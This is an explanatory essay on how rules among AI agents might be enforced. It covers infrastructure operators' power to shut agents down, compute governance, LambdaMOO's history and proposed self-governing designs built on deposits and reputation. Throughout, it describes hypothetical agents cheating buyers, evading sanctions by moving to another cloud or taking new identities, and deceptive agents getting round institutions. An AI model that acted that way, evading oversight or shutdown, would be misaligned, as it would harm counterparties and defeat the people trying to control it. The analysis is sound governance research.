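# Who enforces rules among AI agents: control of computing infrastructure as the final sanction, and its limits

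## Agent societies and the machines they run on

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to find a cheaper supplier may search the web, write to ten firms, compare their offers and place an order. If those firms use their own agents to reply, the agents are dealing with each other and need rules much as people do, such as delivering what the buyer paid for, not posing as someone else and not fixing prices with rivals. Somebody has to enforce those rules. One candidate is whoever runs the machines, since every agent needs computers, accounts and electricity that some person or company controls and can withdraw.

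Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an agent in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools when needed. It generally reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split a complex task between them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counts a product as an agent only if it can work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of outside tools, change things on a computer rather than only converse, and cope with vague instructions.

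Agents have only recently begun to trade with each other. In December 2025, NDTV reported, the AI developer Anthropic ran a week-long classifieds market in which agents haggled and closed deals without human help. For this market, *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and honoured whatever exchanges of goods their agents agreed on. Six months later, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a commercial marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (PYMNTS, 2026).

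### When a population of agents is a society

An agent society is a large population of agents with separate objectives that interact over time under shared rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define the idea. It proposes four properties and argues for each by showing what a system lacks without it.

The first property of an agent society is individualized objectives, meaning that each agent pursues its own interests, or its user's, even when these conflict with the interests of other agents or the whole system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together lack this property, because none of them has any purpose apart from the common product. Individualized objectives can still be alike, so a thousand trading agents that each want to maximise their own profit do have the property.

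The second property is rules and governance. Agents that roam the open internet and bargain through any available channel may meet often, but Lee and colleagues say they do not form a society, because they share no protocol and no way of settling disputes. The third property is autonomy, which means that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. High-frequency trading programs have objectives and strict rules, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so the members of any society there are the trading firms. The last property is scale and complexity. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot that serves billions of people does not qualify either, because its many copies form no lasting relationships with one another.

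Lee and colleagues define rules and governance as constraints imposed by the platform or system that hosts the agents. These constraints cover what agents may do, what they can see, how conflicts end and what follows a violation. Their remedies also rely on the platform provider, which caps allocations, bans a persuasion tactic or penalises misinformation. A population that wrote and enforced its own rules with no host above it would fit this definition badly, though most people would readily call it a society. Lee and colleagues also warn that agents may find ways round rules and penalties, but they treat this mainly as a threat to clean experiments and leave open what a host does about an agent that penalties don't deter.

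They hold that agent societies in the full sense "have not yet been achieved". One simulation they review had 10,000 agents, but the agents shared cooperative objectives. Moltbook, a social network for agents, has enough agents and open-ended interaction, but nobody can tell from its public posts how much the agents decide and how much their users prompt them to do. Project Deal comes closer to having separate objectives, since each agent bargained for a different person, but it had too few agents. Arguments about who enforces rules in agent societies are therefore partly about something that does not exist yet, and their evidence comes from smaller or simpler systems.

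### Blocking, punishing and switching off

Researchers on multi-agent systems worked on rule enforcement long before language models. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes the literature's basic division between regimentation, which makes it impossible to break a rule, and enforcement, which responds to detected breaches.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, gives a worked example of regimentation. On a summer afternoon, an agent that runs an office building tries to earn money by cutting the building's power demand, and proposes letting the cooling water warm by three degrees. A separate checking program calculates that the top floor could reach 28.5 degrees, above the fixed limit of 28, and blocks the command before it reaches the cooling plant. The agent then proposes a two-degree rise with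 an earlier start, which the checker approves. Because every command must pass through the checker, a design like this will fail closed unless someone builds a bypass, meaning that everything the control system governs stops if that system breaks.

Regimentation, or blocking every forbidden action, is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that some rules, such as speed limits, should also give way in an emergency. Its example of enforcement by penalty is a railway where a passenger can board without a ticket but then owes a fine. Ghoroghi's building handles carbon emissions this way because they are too uncertain to check in seconds. An audit later compares the account with the meters, and persistent offenders face sanctions up to exclusion.

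The final sanction is the penalty that remains when all others have failed. For an AI agent, that means losing the ability to run. For example, if a model provider closes the account through which an agent reaches its model, the agent can make no more decisions. Expulsion is a weaker penalty, though it is enough for most purposes. A passenger put off a train for refusing to pay can still walk, and an agent expelled from a marketplace can still trade elsewhere. Ghoroghi observes that an institution's sanctions work only insofar as agents value what the institution controls. An agent may not care about its rating in one marketplace, but it cannot pursue any aim without something to run on.

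### From the marketplace down to the power supply

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud-hosted agent as the joint product of a cloud operator, a model provider, an agent provider, several tool providers and the application's owner. It notes that one party rarely controls every part. The power to stop an agent is also divided among these parties.

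The marketplace or platform is the top layer. The company that runs it keeps the membership list, so it can close an agent's account, hide the agent's offers and, where payments pass through its own system, hold the money. It cannot control what the agent does elsewhere.

The next layer down is the agent's own software and the tools it calls. The firm that deploys the agent usually runs this layer, often on a platform rented from a vendor such as Microsoft or HubSpot, and each tool's provider can refuse the agent's requests. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they surveyed. They found none for four products, including HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx, even though these agents act on their own. Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops all agents at once or withdraws the deployment. The survey relies mainly on public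 documents up to the end of 2025, so some products may have controls that their makers have not described.

A credential is a key, token or certificate that proves to a system that an agent or user is allowed to use it. The deploying firm's administrators usually decide who holds one, increasingly through a large vendor's service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID among the services that manage agents' identities and access over their working life, and *AGL-1* (2026) describes identity services for agents at Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Withdrawing a credential or permission, known as access revocation, leaves the agent's program running but shuts it out of every system that checks for it.

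The model server performs inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and an agent needs it for each decision the model makes. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Any of these companies can refuse an account's requests or slow them with a rate limit, which caps how many requests or how much computing the account may use in a given time. Customers can get around a refusal by switching to another model provider, which nine of the 30 products allow, or by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published by its developer so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

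A firm runs its agent's software on computers rented through a cloud account. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can suspend the account or shut down a single machine without seeing what the agent is doing. Bodea and colleagues built a system that uses special hardware to hide an agent's memory from the cloud operator, whom they treat as a possible adversary. The system does not defend against denial of service, so the operator can still turn off the computer even though it cannot read the agent's memory.

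The data centre and its chips are the layer below the account. The cloud company may own the building or lease space in someone else's, and whoever runs it can disconnect a rack or a whole hall. Chip makers have a weaker hold. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places companies such as Nvidia and TSMC far upstream of everyone else. That position lets them refuse the next order, but they ordinarily cannot switch off a chip that a customer has already installed. Finally, a utility or grid operator can cut electricity to the whole site, though batteries and generators will keep most data centres running for a while.

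The compute layer, as the term is commonly used, includes chips, data centres, cloud accounts, model servers and deployment pipelines, which are the automated steps that take new software or a new model version through testing and approval into service. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a narrower definition that includes only the chips, the clusters and the cloud infrastructure that schedules them. An operator is whoever controls a part of the compute layer and can start, limit or stop what runs on it. One operator may control several parts. Cen and colleagues note that companies often hold several roles at once. Google sells models, cloud computing and an agent platform with its own identity service, so it could stop some agents at every level from the agent platform down to the data centre.

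### A marketplace with one bad seller

An imaginary marketplace has 1,000 agents from 200 firms, running on two clouds and three model providers. The agents are divided evenly, so each firm has five, each cloud hosts 500 and each model provider serves about 333. One agent sells market research but keeps taking payment without delivering. Its firm runs all five of its agents through one cloud account and one model provider account.

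The marketplace could have prevented this by regimentation, holding every payment until the buyer confirms delivery. It could also punish the agent by taking a fine out of a deposit or cutting its rating. Suppose the marketplace does not hold payments, and the agent keeps selling despite the fines. These are the parties who could still stop the agent, and the others they would stop along with it.

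| Layer | Who could stop the agent | Who else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | The company that runs it | Nobody, or the firm's other four agents if the company bans the whole firm; all five can trade elsewhere |
| Agent software and tools | The firm itself, its platform vendor, or the provider of a tool the agent needs | Nobody, if the agent has its own stop control; otherwise the firm's other four agents |
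| Credentials | The firm's administrators or the identity service | Nobody, if each agent has its own credential; otherwise all agents that share it |
| Model server | One of the three model providers | The firm's other four agents if the provider closes the account; about 332 others if it takes the whole service down |
| Cloud account | One of the two cloud companies | The other four agents and anything else the firm runs there, perhaps its website or payroll |
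| Data centre and chips | Whoever runs the building | Every program on the same machines, including those of strangers to the marketplace |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Everything on the site, which could include all 499 other agents on that cloud |

Sanctions at lower layers harm more bystanders and are harder to evade, though even a power cut does not stop the agent if the firm can start a copy on the second cloud. Operators of the lower layers also know less about the breach. The cheated buyers and the marketplace know that nothing arrived, but the cloud company sees only a customer who pays its bills, unless somebody passes it logs of what the agent did. Passing them on takes time. The stopping time runs from the agent's first breach to the moment it can do nothing more. It is the sum of the times taken by detection, decision and propagation, which is the spread of the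 order to all the systems that must carry it out. If the agent takes one payment a minute, a stopping time of six hours means 360 payments with nothing in return.

People disagree about how much operators' power to shut agents down matters. Some see operators as the last enforcers of any rule among agents, because only they can stop an agent that has ignored every other penalty. Others hold that agents can enforce most rules among themselves through deposits, reputations and refusals to deal, so the outcome seldom depends on the operator. Still others think this power is a greater danger than rule-breaking agents, because the few companies that hold it can also stop agents that have broken no rule, or do so on someone else's orders.

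## The case that whoever runs the machines is the last enforcer

The claim that operators are the last enforcers of any rule among agents rests on five premises.

1. A rule restrains an agent that would gain by breaking it only if something happens to agents that ignore it.
2. A fine, a bad reputation or expulsion takes away money, future customers or membership, so it binds only an agent that needs those things.
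3. Some agents will need none of them.
4. Every agent needs computation, because without it the agent cannot take another step.
5. Operators control that computation and can withdraw it.

If all five hold, only an operator's sanction works on an agent that is indifferent to every other penalty.

Thomas Hobbes gave the first premise its best-known form in 1651, when he wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Regimentation is an exception, since a rule that no agent can break needs no penalty. But the program that blocks forbidden actions also runs on a machine, and whoever runs that machine can alter or remove the program.

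The third premise is more plausible for AI agents than for people. A fine matters to an agent only if its objective or instructions make money matter, and a rating matters only if the agent expects to trade again under the same name. An agent told to raise as much cash as possible by Friday has no reason to protect a rating it won't need afterward. But the agent usually belongs to a firm that does care about fines, so a court can penalize the firm even when no penalty would change the agent's behavior. The argument applies fully only when the owner is also indifferent to penalties, or is unknown, bankrupt or outside any court's reach.

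An operator can stop an agent by cutting off its computation, whatever the agent wants, whereas a fine works by giving the agent a reason to behave differently. The argument is weakest in the step from the fourth premise to the fifth, because every agent needs some computation but may not need any particular operator's. If an agent can move, one operator's refusal is only another expulsion, and some agents may run on machines that no operator will stop. The argument therefore holds only if operators are few or act together.

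### Why computing is easier to control than software

Compute governance is the use of control over chips and data centres to influence how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is feasible because computing power has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper focuses on developers and very large training runs, so each property needs checking for a running agent, which uses far less computing power.

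Large AI computing is detectable because it takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building of that kind can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. They estimate that one running copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so a single agent leaves no such trace. They also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts. The owner would have to monitor and report on its customers to provide that information, which raises privacy concerns.

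Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. The holder normally does this with access-control software, but can also disconnect the chip from the network or the power supply. Hackers may use someone else's chips for a time, but the owner can lock them out after discovering them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The chip holder's power to exclude applies almost fully to agents. A developer that has published a model cannot recall the copies, but each copy still needs a chip to run on, and the chip's holder can stop it from running.

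Computing can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations they perform per second, how much memory they have and how fast they exchange data, so a regulator can set a threshold above which special duties apply. An operator can also measure and cap the computing that an agent uses. But the amount used is poor evidence that an agent broke a rule, because a seller that takes payment for market research and never writes it probably uses less computing than an honest one.

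The last property, supply chain concentration, means that a few firms dominate the main steps in making advanced AI chips, and a single manufacturer produces the large majority of them. That gives governments a place to apply export controls, but concentration among cloud companies matters more for an agent that is already running. Sastry and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented computing outside China, so an agent that all three refuse has far fewer places to go. But it needs only a small provider with a few dozen chips to spare, or a model provider that rents from one, while a developer who needs tens of thousands of linked chips would struggle to find them outside the largest clouds.

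### What a cloud company can do to a customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the companies that run the chips, which it calls compute providers. It proposes that they help regulators as banks and airlines already do, by checking customers, keeping records and refusing service when the rules require it. The paper describes four capacities and judges how feasible each was with 2024 technology. The last column of the table applies each capacity to a running agent.

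| Capacity | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 | Use against a running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects buildings, networks and stored models | Feasible against opportunists, but not against well-funded expert attackers | Makes it harder to steal a model and run it elsewhere |
| Record keeping | Keeps records of customers and their usage | Highly feasible, and already common | Links the agent's account to a real customer after a breach |
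| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how much computing it uses | Likely feasible for identity and large jobs; impossible for finer detail without seeing the customer's code or data | Confirms who is paying, but seldom what the agent did |
| Enforcing | Limits or withdraws computing | Highly feasible for an account; impossible for a particular model without seeing code or data | Stops the customer's agents, usually all of them together |

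The two ratings for enforcement matter most here. A cloud company can close the account of the firm whose agent cheats in the imaginary marketplace, but it cannot tell by itself which of the firm's five agents is the cheat. Heim and colleagues mention milder measures, such as turning off one job, reducing its computing power or fining the customer, but to use them well the company has to know which job to act on.

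The operator does not have to detect violations by itself. Heim and colleagues distinguish verification from enforcement, partly because a provider may act on information from other sources, such as the police. A marketplace could also provide this information by naming the account and forwarding buyers' complaints. The operator would then carry out a judgment that others had reached. This role is more modest than "last enforcer" may suggest, and agents or their marketplace could still make all the rules.

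Some of the proposal does not fit agents well. Heim and colleagues want scrutiny only for customers that use enough computing to develop or deploy the most advanced models, and most firms with a handful of agents would fall far below any such threshold. Their definition of a compute provider also excludes services that offer ready-made models, which most current agents depend on for every decision. A model provider is arguably better placed to enforce rules, since it receives an agent's requests directly and can refuse them one account at a time.

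In January 2025, President Trump revoked their main legal example, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and was a first step toward having cloud companies identify foreign customers. The technical ratings do not depend on it. Its computing rules dealt with reporting on training runs and large clusters, so they never obliged anyone to cut off a misbehaving agent.

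### LambdaMOO, where the administrators tried to step back

Compute governance shows that operators can exclude whom they like. LambdaMOO, a text-only online world of the 1990s, tested whether they can avoid becoming enforcers. Players typed to move around a sprawling house, talk to whoever was in the room, and program new rooms and objects. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, Pavel Curtis, a researcher at the Xerox PARC laboratory in California, opened it to the public in February 1991, and within a year it had thousands of registered players.

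Curtis and a few other administrators, known as wizards, controlled the software. *Virtual(ly) Law* (1996), the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin's chapter in Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy Cyberstates and Pirate Utopias*, describes how early on they set the rules of conduct, rationed disk space, tried to settle quarrels and occasionally destroyed an incorrigible player's character. As the number of players grew, the wizards added registration and several kinds of blacklist but still could not keep up, according to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*.

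On 9 December 1992, with more than 800 people a week connecting from almost 30 countries, Curtis posted a notice that the wizards were giving up discipline and arbitration. They would only keep the system running and guard it against unauthorised access, and the players would have to deal with one another's behaviour. He openly kept the final sanction. Some players had pointed out that he could shut the system down at any moment, and he agreed that "my finger is, after all, the one on the boot button". He added that they had nothing to fear for the foreseeable future.

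The wizards' abstention lasted about three months. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997) describes how, in March 1993, a player called Mr. Bungle used a program to send violent sexual text to the screens of female-presenting characters. Players met to condemn him, but they had no procedure for judging him and no way to remove him. One wizard, reluctantly and on his own authority, permanently expelled him. Curtis then created a system of petitions and ballots, again by decree, and the first ballot set up a formal process for disputes, with registered mediators.

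Under this system, any player who met minimal criteria could propose a software change that served a social purpose. A petition with ten signatures went to the wizards, who were supposed to check only that its subject was suitable and that it was precise enough to carry out, technically feasible, safe for the system and lawful. Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo* explains that the petition then needed more support to reach a ballot and a two-to-one majority to pass. Even then, somebody with a wizard's powers had to change the code, so the players depended on the wizards to carry out every law they passed.

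Dr_Jest, supposedly Mr. Bungle under a new name, soon tested the new process. He did not care what the other players thought of him, and he abused one of them and refused to recognise the mediation that followed. The dispute ended in his permanent exclusion, which did not require his consent. If he really was Mr. Bungle, his earlier expulsion had not kept him out, because the wizards did not control the computer he used and he could register again.

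On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that the experiment had failed. In three and a half years they had learnt that "the line between 'technical' and 'social' is not a clear one", and they would no longer put up with the harassment that followed each time they crossed it. Stivale describes an example from the previous year. The software barred arbitrators from judging anyone with whom they had been in a dispute. A player called Tchinek lodged a dispute against every arbitrator at once, then withdrew it, so none of them could hear a case against him. The wizards immediately repaired the loophole, an ordinary programming change that also stopped a player from exempting himself from arbitration.

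The second notice gave the wizards a veto over ballots and arbitrators' rulings, and it based their authority on the hardware. So long as LambdaMOO ran on one machine at one site, subject to real laws, "there will be those deemed responsible for the use of that hardware". The wizards ruled out letting players elect wizards whom Curtis did not trust, and they also ruled out having a computer carry out wizards' commands with no human involved. In exchange, they offered players one new right, to close LambdaMOO by vote. If at least as many players voted to close it as to keep it, the wizards would shut it down after eight weeks.

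The notice is good evidence that operators cannot stay neutral. Someone has to decide which bugs to fix and whose access to restore, and some of those decisions will settle a dispute. It is weaker evidence that the players could not have governed themselves, because it is the wizards' own account, written after they had lost patience. Their reasoning also assumes a single machine. An agent society spread over two clouds and three model providers has several sets of operators, who may disagree.

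### Stopping an agent and making it comply

Switching an agent off can stop it from breaking a rule, but many important rules require an agent to act, such as by delivering goods, correcting a false statement or repaying a debt. A stopped agent can do none of these. If an operator stops the seller that never delivers its market research, the cheated buyers still have neither the research nor their money. The operator can therefore help enforce such rules only by threatening to switch the agent off.

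However, the threat of shutdown is subject to the second premise like any other penalty: it influences only an agent or owner that values staying in operation. Most will, but an agent that has nearly finished its task has little to lose, as does one with copies elsewhere. The argument therefore proves less than it seems to. An operator can stop any agent that depends on its machines, even one that doesn't care about being stopped, but it can make only some of them comply.

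LambdaMOO also has an example of a threat that worked. In 1994 several players accused another, SamIAm, of abuse and threats. One accuser complained to the administrator of the computer system at SamIAm's workplace. SamIAm needed internet access for a research project, so he agreed to stop using sites like LambdaMOO altogether, before the players' own process had ruled on the charges. Stivale, who tells the story, was on friendly terms with SamIAm and thought the treatment unjust. On that account, an operator one layer below LambdaMOO could make him leave because it controlled his internet access, which he needed more than LambdaMOO.

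Another objection is that a power kept for the last resort may play little part in keeping everyday order. LambdaMOO's players voted for a code of manners that advised anyone with a complaint to ask the offender to stop, then to use commands to silence him or eject him from a room, and only then to consider arbitration. Players who disliked the rules could also leave. *Phantoms Crashers and Harassers* (2020), on the rules of social virtual reality, cites the legal scholar David Post's prediction that users would choose among competing platforms and so largely determine the law of cyberspace themselves. If most agents behave well because they want to trade again, an operator's ability to switch them off explains very little of their behavior.

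Defenders of the operator view answer that a threat works without being used. People pay parking fines without meeting a bailiff, partly because they know that one could come. The logic fits in one inequality. Let *g* be what an agent's owner gains by cheating before anyone stops it, *L* what the owner loses if the operator cuts the agent off, and *p* the chance that the operator does so. An owner who cares only about money will keep the rule if

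*p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose the cheating seller takes $10 a minute for the six hours before the operator can act, so *g* is $3,600. If losing the cloud account would cost its firm $20,000 in other business, any chance of shutdown above 18 percent is enough to deter the firm, and the operator never has to act. If the firm can move to the second cloud for $500, even a guaranteed shutdown will not deter it.

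The reply is logically sound but hard to test, because shutdowns would be absent both where the threat works and where nobody needs it. LambdaMOO offers better evidence. For a few months after December 1992, its operators were publicly committed to not intervening, and Curtis later said that hassles and unfriendliness there had become more annoying. This somewhat favours the defenders, but the population was also growing and the players did not yet have courts or ballots of their own, so the trouble may have come from the lack of any enforcer at all.

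## The case that agents can enforce rules among themselves

LambdaMOO's players had no deposits to lose, and they had no courts until the administrators created them. Communities with both have often kept order with little help from a higher authority. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described one in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). New York's diamond dealers agree, when they join their trading club, to take disputes to its arbitrators. If a member does not pay an award, the club posts the member's name and tells other diamond exchanges around the world, and soon nobody will deal with that member. The winner can also go to a state court, but the losing member usually settles first to avoid being shut out of the trade.

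People often keep agreements because breaking them would lose them money or reputation. A tenant looks after a flat to get the deposit back, and a builder finishes the job because the neighbours will ask about it. Police and bailiffs can step in when these arrangements fail, but most people who keep a promise never think of them. If agents can do the same, operators will need to step in about as rarely as bailiffs do.

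Hobbes thought agreements needed force behind them, but he also thought reputation gave people a reason to keep their promises. In *Leviathan* he answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replies that no group will knowingly accept someone who reasons this way, and that nobody survives for long alone. His case for a sovereign rests on the narrower problem that nobody can safely carry out their side of a bargain first unless some power will make the other side do the same. An agent that pays for market research before receiving it has this problem, but a deposit from the seller does much to solve it without a sovereign.

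The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that groups can enforce their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations, and identified eight principles that the lasting ones had in common. One is graduated sanctions, which start light and grow heavier with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, someone who broke the rules of the common land for the first time might owe the guard some sake, while a persistent offender could be ostracised and finally banished. A light first penalty lets someone who made a mistake return to good standing, and it also shows everyone else that the guards are watching. Another principle is that the government leaves the community free to organise itself, so even these groups depended on a greater power not to interfere.

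Ostrom and her colleagues also tested the idea in the laboratory. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for self-governing agents, summarises the results. Players who shared a resource and could not talk achieved 37 percent of the best possible return, while groups that could talk repeatedly and choose their own sanctions achieved 97 to 100 percent. Dante (2025) repeated the experiment with five language-model agents, which reached 100 percent when they had both agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only talk. In this small sample, agents needed sanctions more than people do, though they could decide for themselves when to use them. However, laboratory players cannot refuse to pay a fine, because the experimenter runs the game.

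### Courts and legislatures in software

Researchers began building institutions for software agents about 25 years ago. Ghoroghi describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable list of roles and rules, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. An early model was a fish auction. A buyer's agent had to register and show that it had credit before it could bid, and it could bid only while a lot was on sale. Each agent sent its messages through a program called a governor, which passed on only those that the rules allowed at that moment. Pitt and colleagues (2012) later put Ostrom's principles into formal logic so that a computer could apply them.

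AgentCity also lets agents make laws. An agent that wants a new rule needs four other sponsors, and at least 60 percent of the agents must take part in the vote. The winning rule becomes a smart contract, a program that carries out its own terms. It is stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep in identical copies. Other software carries out the work within these contracts, and people judge breaches. Every agent traces back to a human owner, who puts down a stake and can lose part of it if the agent misbehaves. Agents can legislate only on who does which task, for how much and by when. People write the constitution and the voting procedure, which agents cannot amend.

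In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Ruan proposes a more elaborate version of the same three branches. An independent branch checks each result before anyone can use it, and passes contested cases to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that makes decisions through votes and smart contracts on a blockchain. An offender can lose its stake and its incoming payments. Ruan describes the document as a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and illustrates the design with an imagined cross-border financial settlement.

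Ruan's other proposal, *Governance by Design* (2026), describes the institutions a population of agents would need. It draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions by the same four to get sixteen institutions, including a judiciary and a body that enforces rules with graduated sanctions. Ruan then looked for them in the community around OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that people run on their own computers or cloud accounts, with no central operator. In public documents, Ruan found at most 19 percent of 64 expected functions, and no coordination among those that existed.

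That survey is weak evidence against the idea that agents left alone will build courts, because OpenClaw had been public for only a few months and another checklist might have given a different score. Ruan also calls the scheme a design specification and warns that deceptive agents will try to get around its institutions. Three of the proposals come from the NetX Foundation, which has a commercial stake in the answer because the agent economy proposed in the working paper would run on the foundation's blockchain and token.

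### Penalties that an agent may not remember

A warning works only if somebody remembers it, and *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base by proposing entries and voting on them. Sanctions rise from a warning to a rate limit, then to suspension of privileges and finally a ban. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning first goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less, to give its owner time to repair it.

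Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not remember being penalized. Johnson concedes that sanctions merely contain such agents unless their owners are paying attention. A rate limit slows the harm and a suspension caps it, but neither gives the agent a reason to behave better. Most of the ladder then amounts to milder ways of switching the agent off, which someone who controls access has to apply. Attentive owners do remember penalties, so Johnson's protocol also notifies owners at the higher levels and relies on them to pause or repair the agent.

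Johnson tested part of the protocol in a simulation of 100 scripted agents, none of which used a language model. The agents were of seven types, including honest voters, flatterers who copy the most respected member, and patient cheats who build up trust before exploiting it. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and Johnson repeated each setup 30 times.

| Share of accepted entries that were good | 40 of 100 agents honest | 25 of 100 agents honest |
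|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weighting | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without secret voting | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Without sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation helped, especially when honest agents were scarce. Keeping votes secret until everyone had voted helped even more, because it stopped the flatterers from copying. The sanctions made no difference, because no agent broke enough rules to trigger one. Johnson thinks reputation may have dealt with the cheats first, and that the thresholds may also have been too lenient. But Johnson also reports that 3 to 7 percent of honest or malfunctioning agents received serious sanctions by mistake, which is hard to reconcile with no sanctions being triggered. The simulation supports using reputation to discount bad advice, but it leaves graduated sanctions among agents untested.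 Discounting an agent's vote is also easier than making it deliver goods or repay a debt.

### What a deposit can deter

Deposits have a clearer logic. The inequality for the threat of shutdown works here too, with a deposit *S* as the loss and *p* as the chance of losing it. The deposit deters any gain *g* for which

*g* < *pS*.

A deposit of $100 and a 20 percent chance of detection at each sale deter an agent from cheating if it gains less than $20 a sale. The threshold is the same if the agent keeps cheating until it is caught. Such an agent makes five dishonest sales on average, counting the one that exposes it. At $10 a sale it collects $50 and loses the $100 deposit, but at $30 a sale it collects $150 and comes out ahead. Ruan and Zhang use the same condition for AgentCity but add a factor for the share of the deposit that an offender loses. If that share is half, the $20 threshold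 falls to $10.

Deposits have two advantages over shutdown. The owner has already handed over the money, so they cannot avoid the penalty by moving the agent to another cloud. The deposit can also compensate the victims, which shutdown cannot do. If the market-research seller cheats ten buyers of $10 each, a $100 deposit repays them all.

The main drawback is that the deposit must be large. The cheating seller could take $3,600 in six hours, so with a 20 percent chance of detection, deterring it would take a deposit of more than $18,000. Many honest firms could not afford to tie up that much money. If buyers' complaints raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, a little over $4,000 would be enough. But detection and judging cost money too. Ruan and Zhang expect AgentCity's treasury to take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 under the default settings, until people adjust them.

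A deposit also deters only an owner who minds losing it. Ruan and Zhang concede that someone willing to accept the loss can keep misbehaving until they are caught. The case for operators is about agents that are indifferent in this way. Deposits make such agents rarer and more expensive to run but do not eliminate them.

### Cheap names

Reputation alone gives less protection than deposits, because an agent can abandon a bad name. Bad reviews can cost the owner no more than the future profit from a good name or the cost of obtaining and building up a replacement, whichever is smaller. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the risk of losing a name worth $500 would deter cheating for gains up to $100. If a new name that buyers trust equally costs $2, the threshold drops to 40 cents. LambdaMOO may have had the same problem, if Dr_Jest was an expelled user returning under a new name.

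Communities usually respond by distrusting newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyses how this burdens honest newcomers, who have to earn their way in too. Johnson gives new agents the smallest voting weight and queues their contributions for closer inspection. But creating an identity costs an agent's owner almost nothing, so Johnson accepts that thousands of new identities could together outvote the trusted members, and that a patient attacker can wait out the probation. Johnson therefore wants to limit how fast anyone can create identities and to charge whoever runs the agents a registration fee. Requiring a separate deposit for each identity has a similar effect, since a thousand identities at $100 each would tie up $100,000.

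The other remedy is to attach each agent to a person or company that cannot be replaced as easily. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public registry to do this, as part of its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each registered agent carries a signed credential recording its authority, and a counterparty's software checks for a valid credential before dealing with an agent and refuses if there is none. A program attached to each agent also monitors its behaviour and can restrict what it may do before it has broken any rule, for example if it starts copying itself or opening unexpected connections.

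This kind of refusal is already happening in a crude form. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because they lack agreed standards for verifying an agent or deciding who is liable for it. As a result, they turn away good agents along with bad ones. AULA would let banks choose which agents to admit. By the proposal's own account, however, it would not prevent anyone from running an open-weight model on hardware outside the system. Banks and airlines would refuse an unregistered copy, which would matter a great deal if it were used to book flights but very little if it were used to send spam.

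### Where the designs still need a host

All five designs give some of the enforcement to agents, their owners or the firms they deal with, but each design also depends on machines that somebody runs.

| Design | Main penalties | Evidence so far | Work left to a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang | Loss of stake, reputation and tasks | Pilot with five agents and mock contracts; main experiment unfinished at publication | Freezing suspect tasks; keeping logs outside the blockchain |
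| Social contract, Ruan | Loss of stake and payments | Worked example on paper | Running the sealed hardware in which agents work; keeping the logs |
| Parsonian institutions, Ruan | Graduated sanctions, economic penalties | Survey of OpenClaw, which did not test the design | Running whatever contracts and security systems enforce the rules |
| Deliberative Curation, Johnson | Warning, rate limit, suspension, ban | Simulation in which no sanction took effect | Applying sanctions through a trusted central program; pausing agents |
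| AULA, *Law at the Speed of AI* | Refusal by counterparties, narrower permissions | Simulations unfinished at publication | Keeping the registry and each agent's current status |

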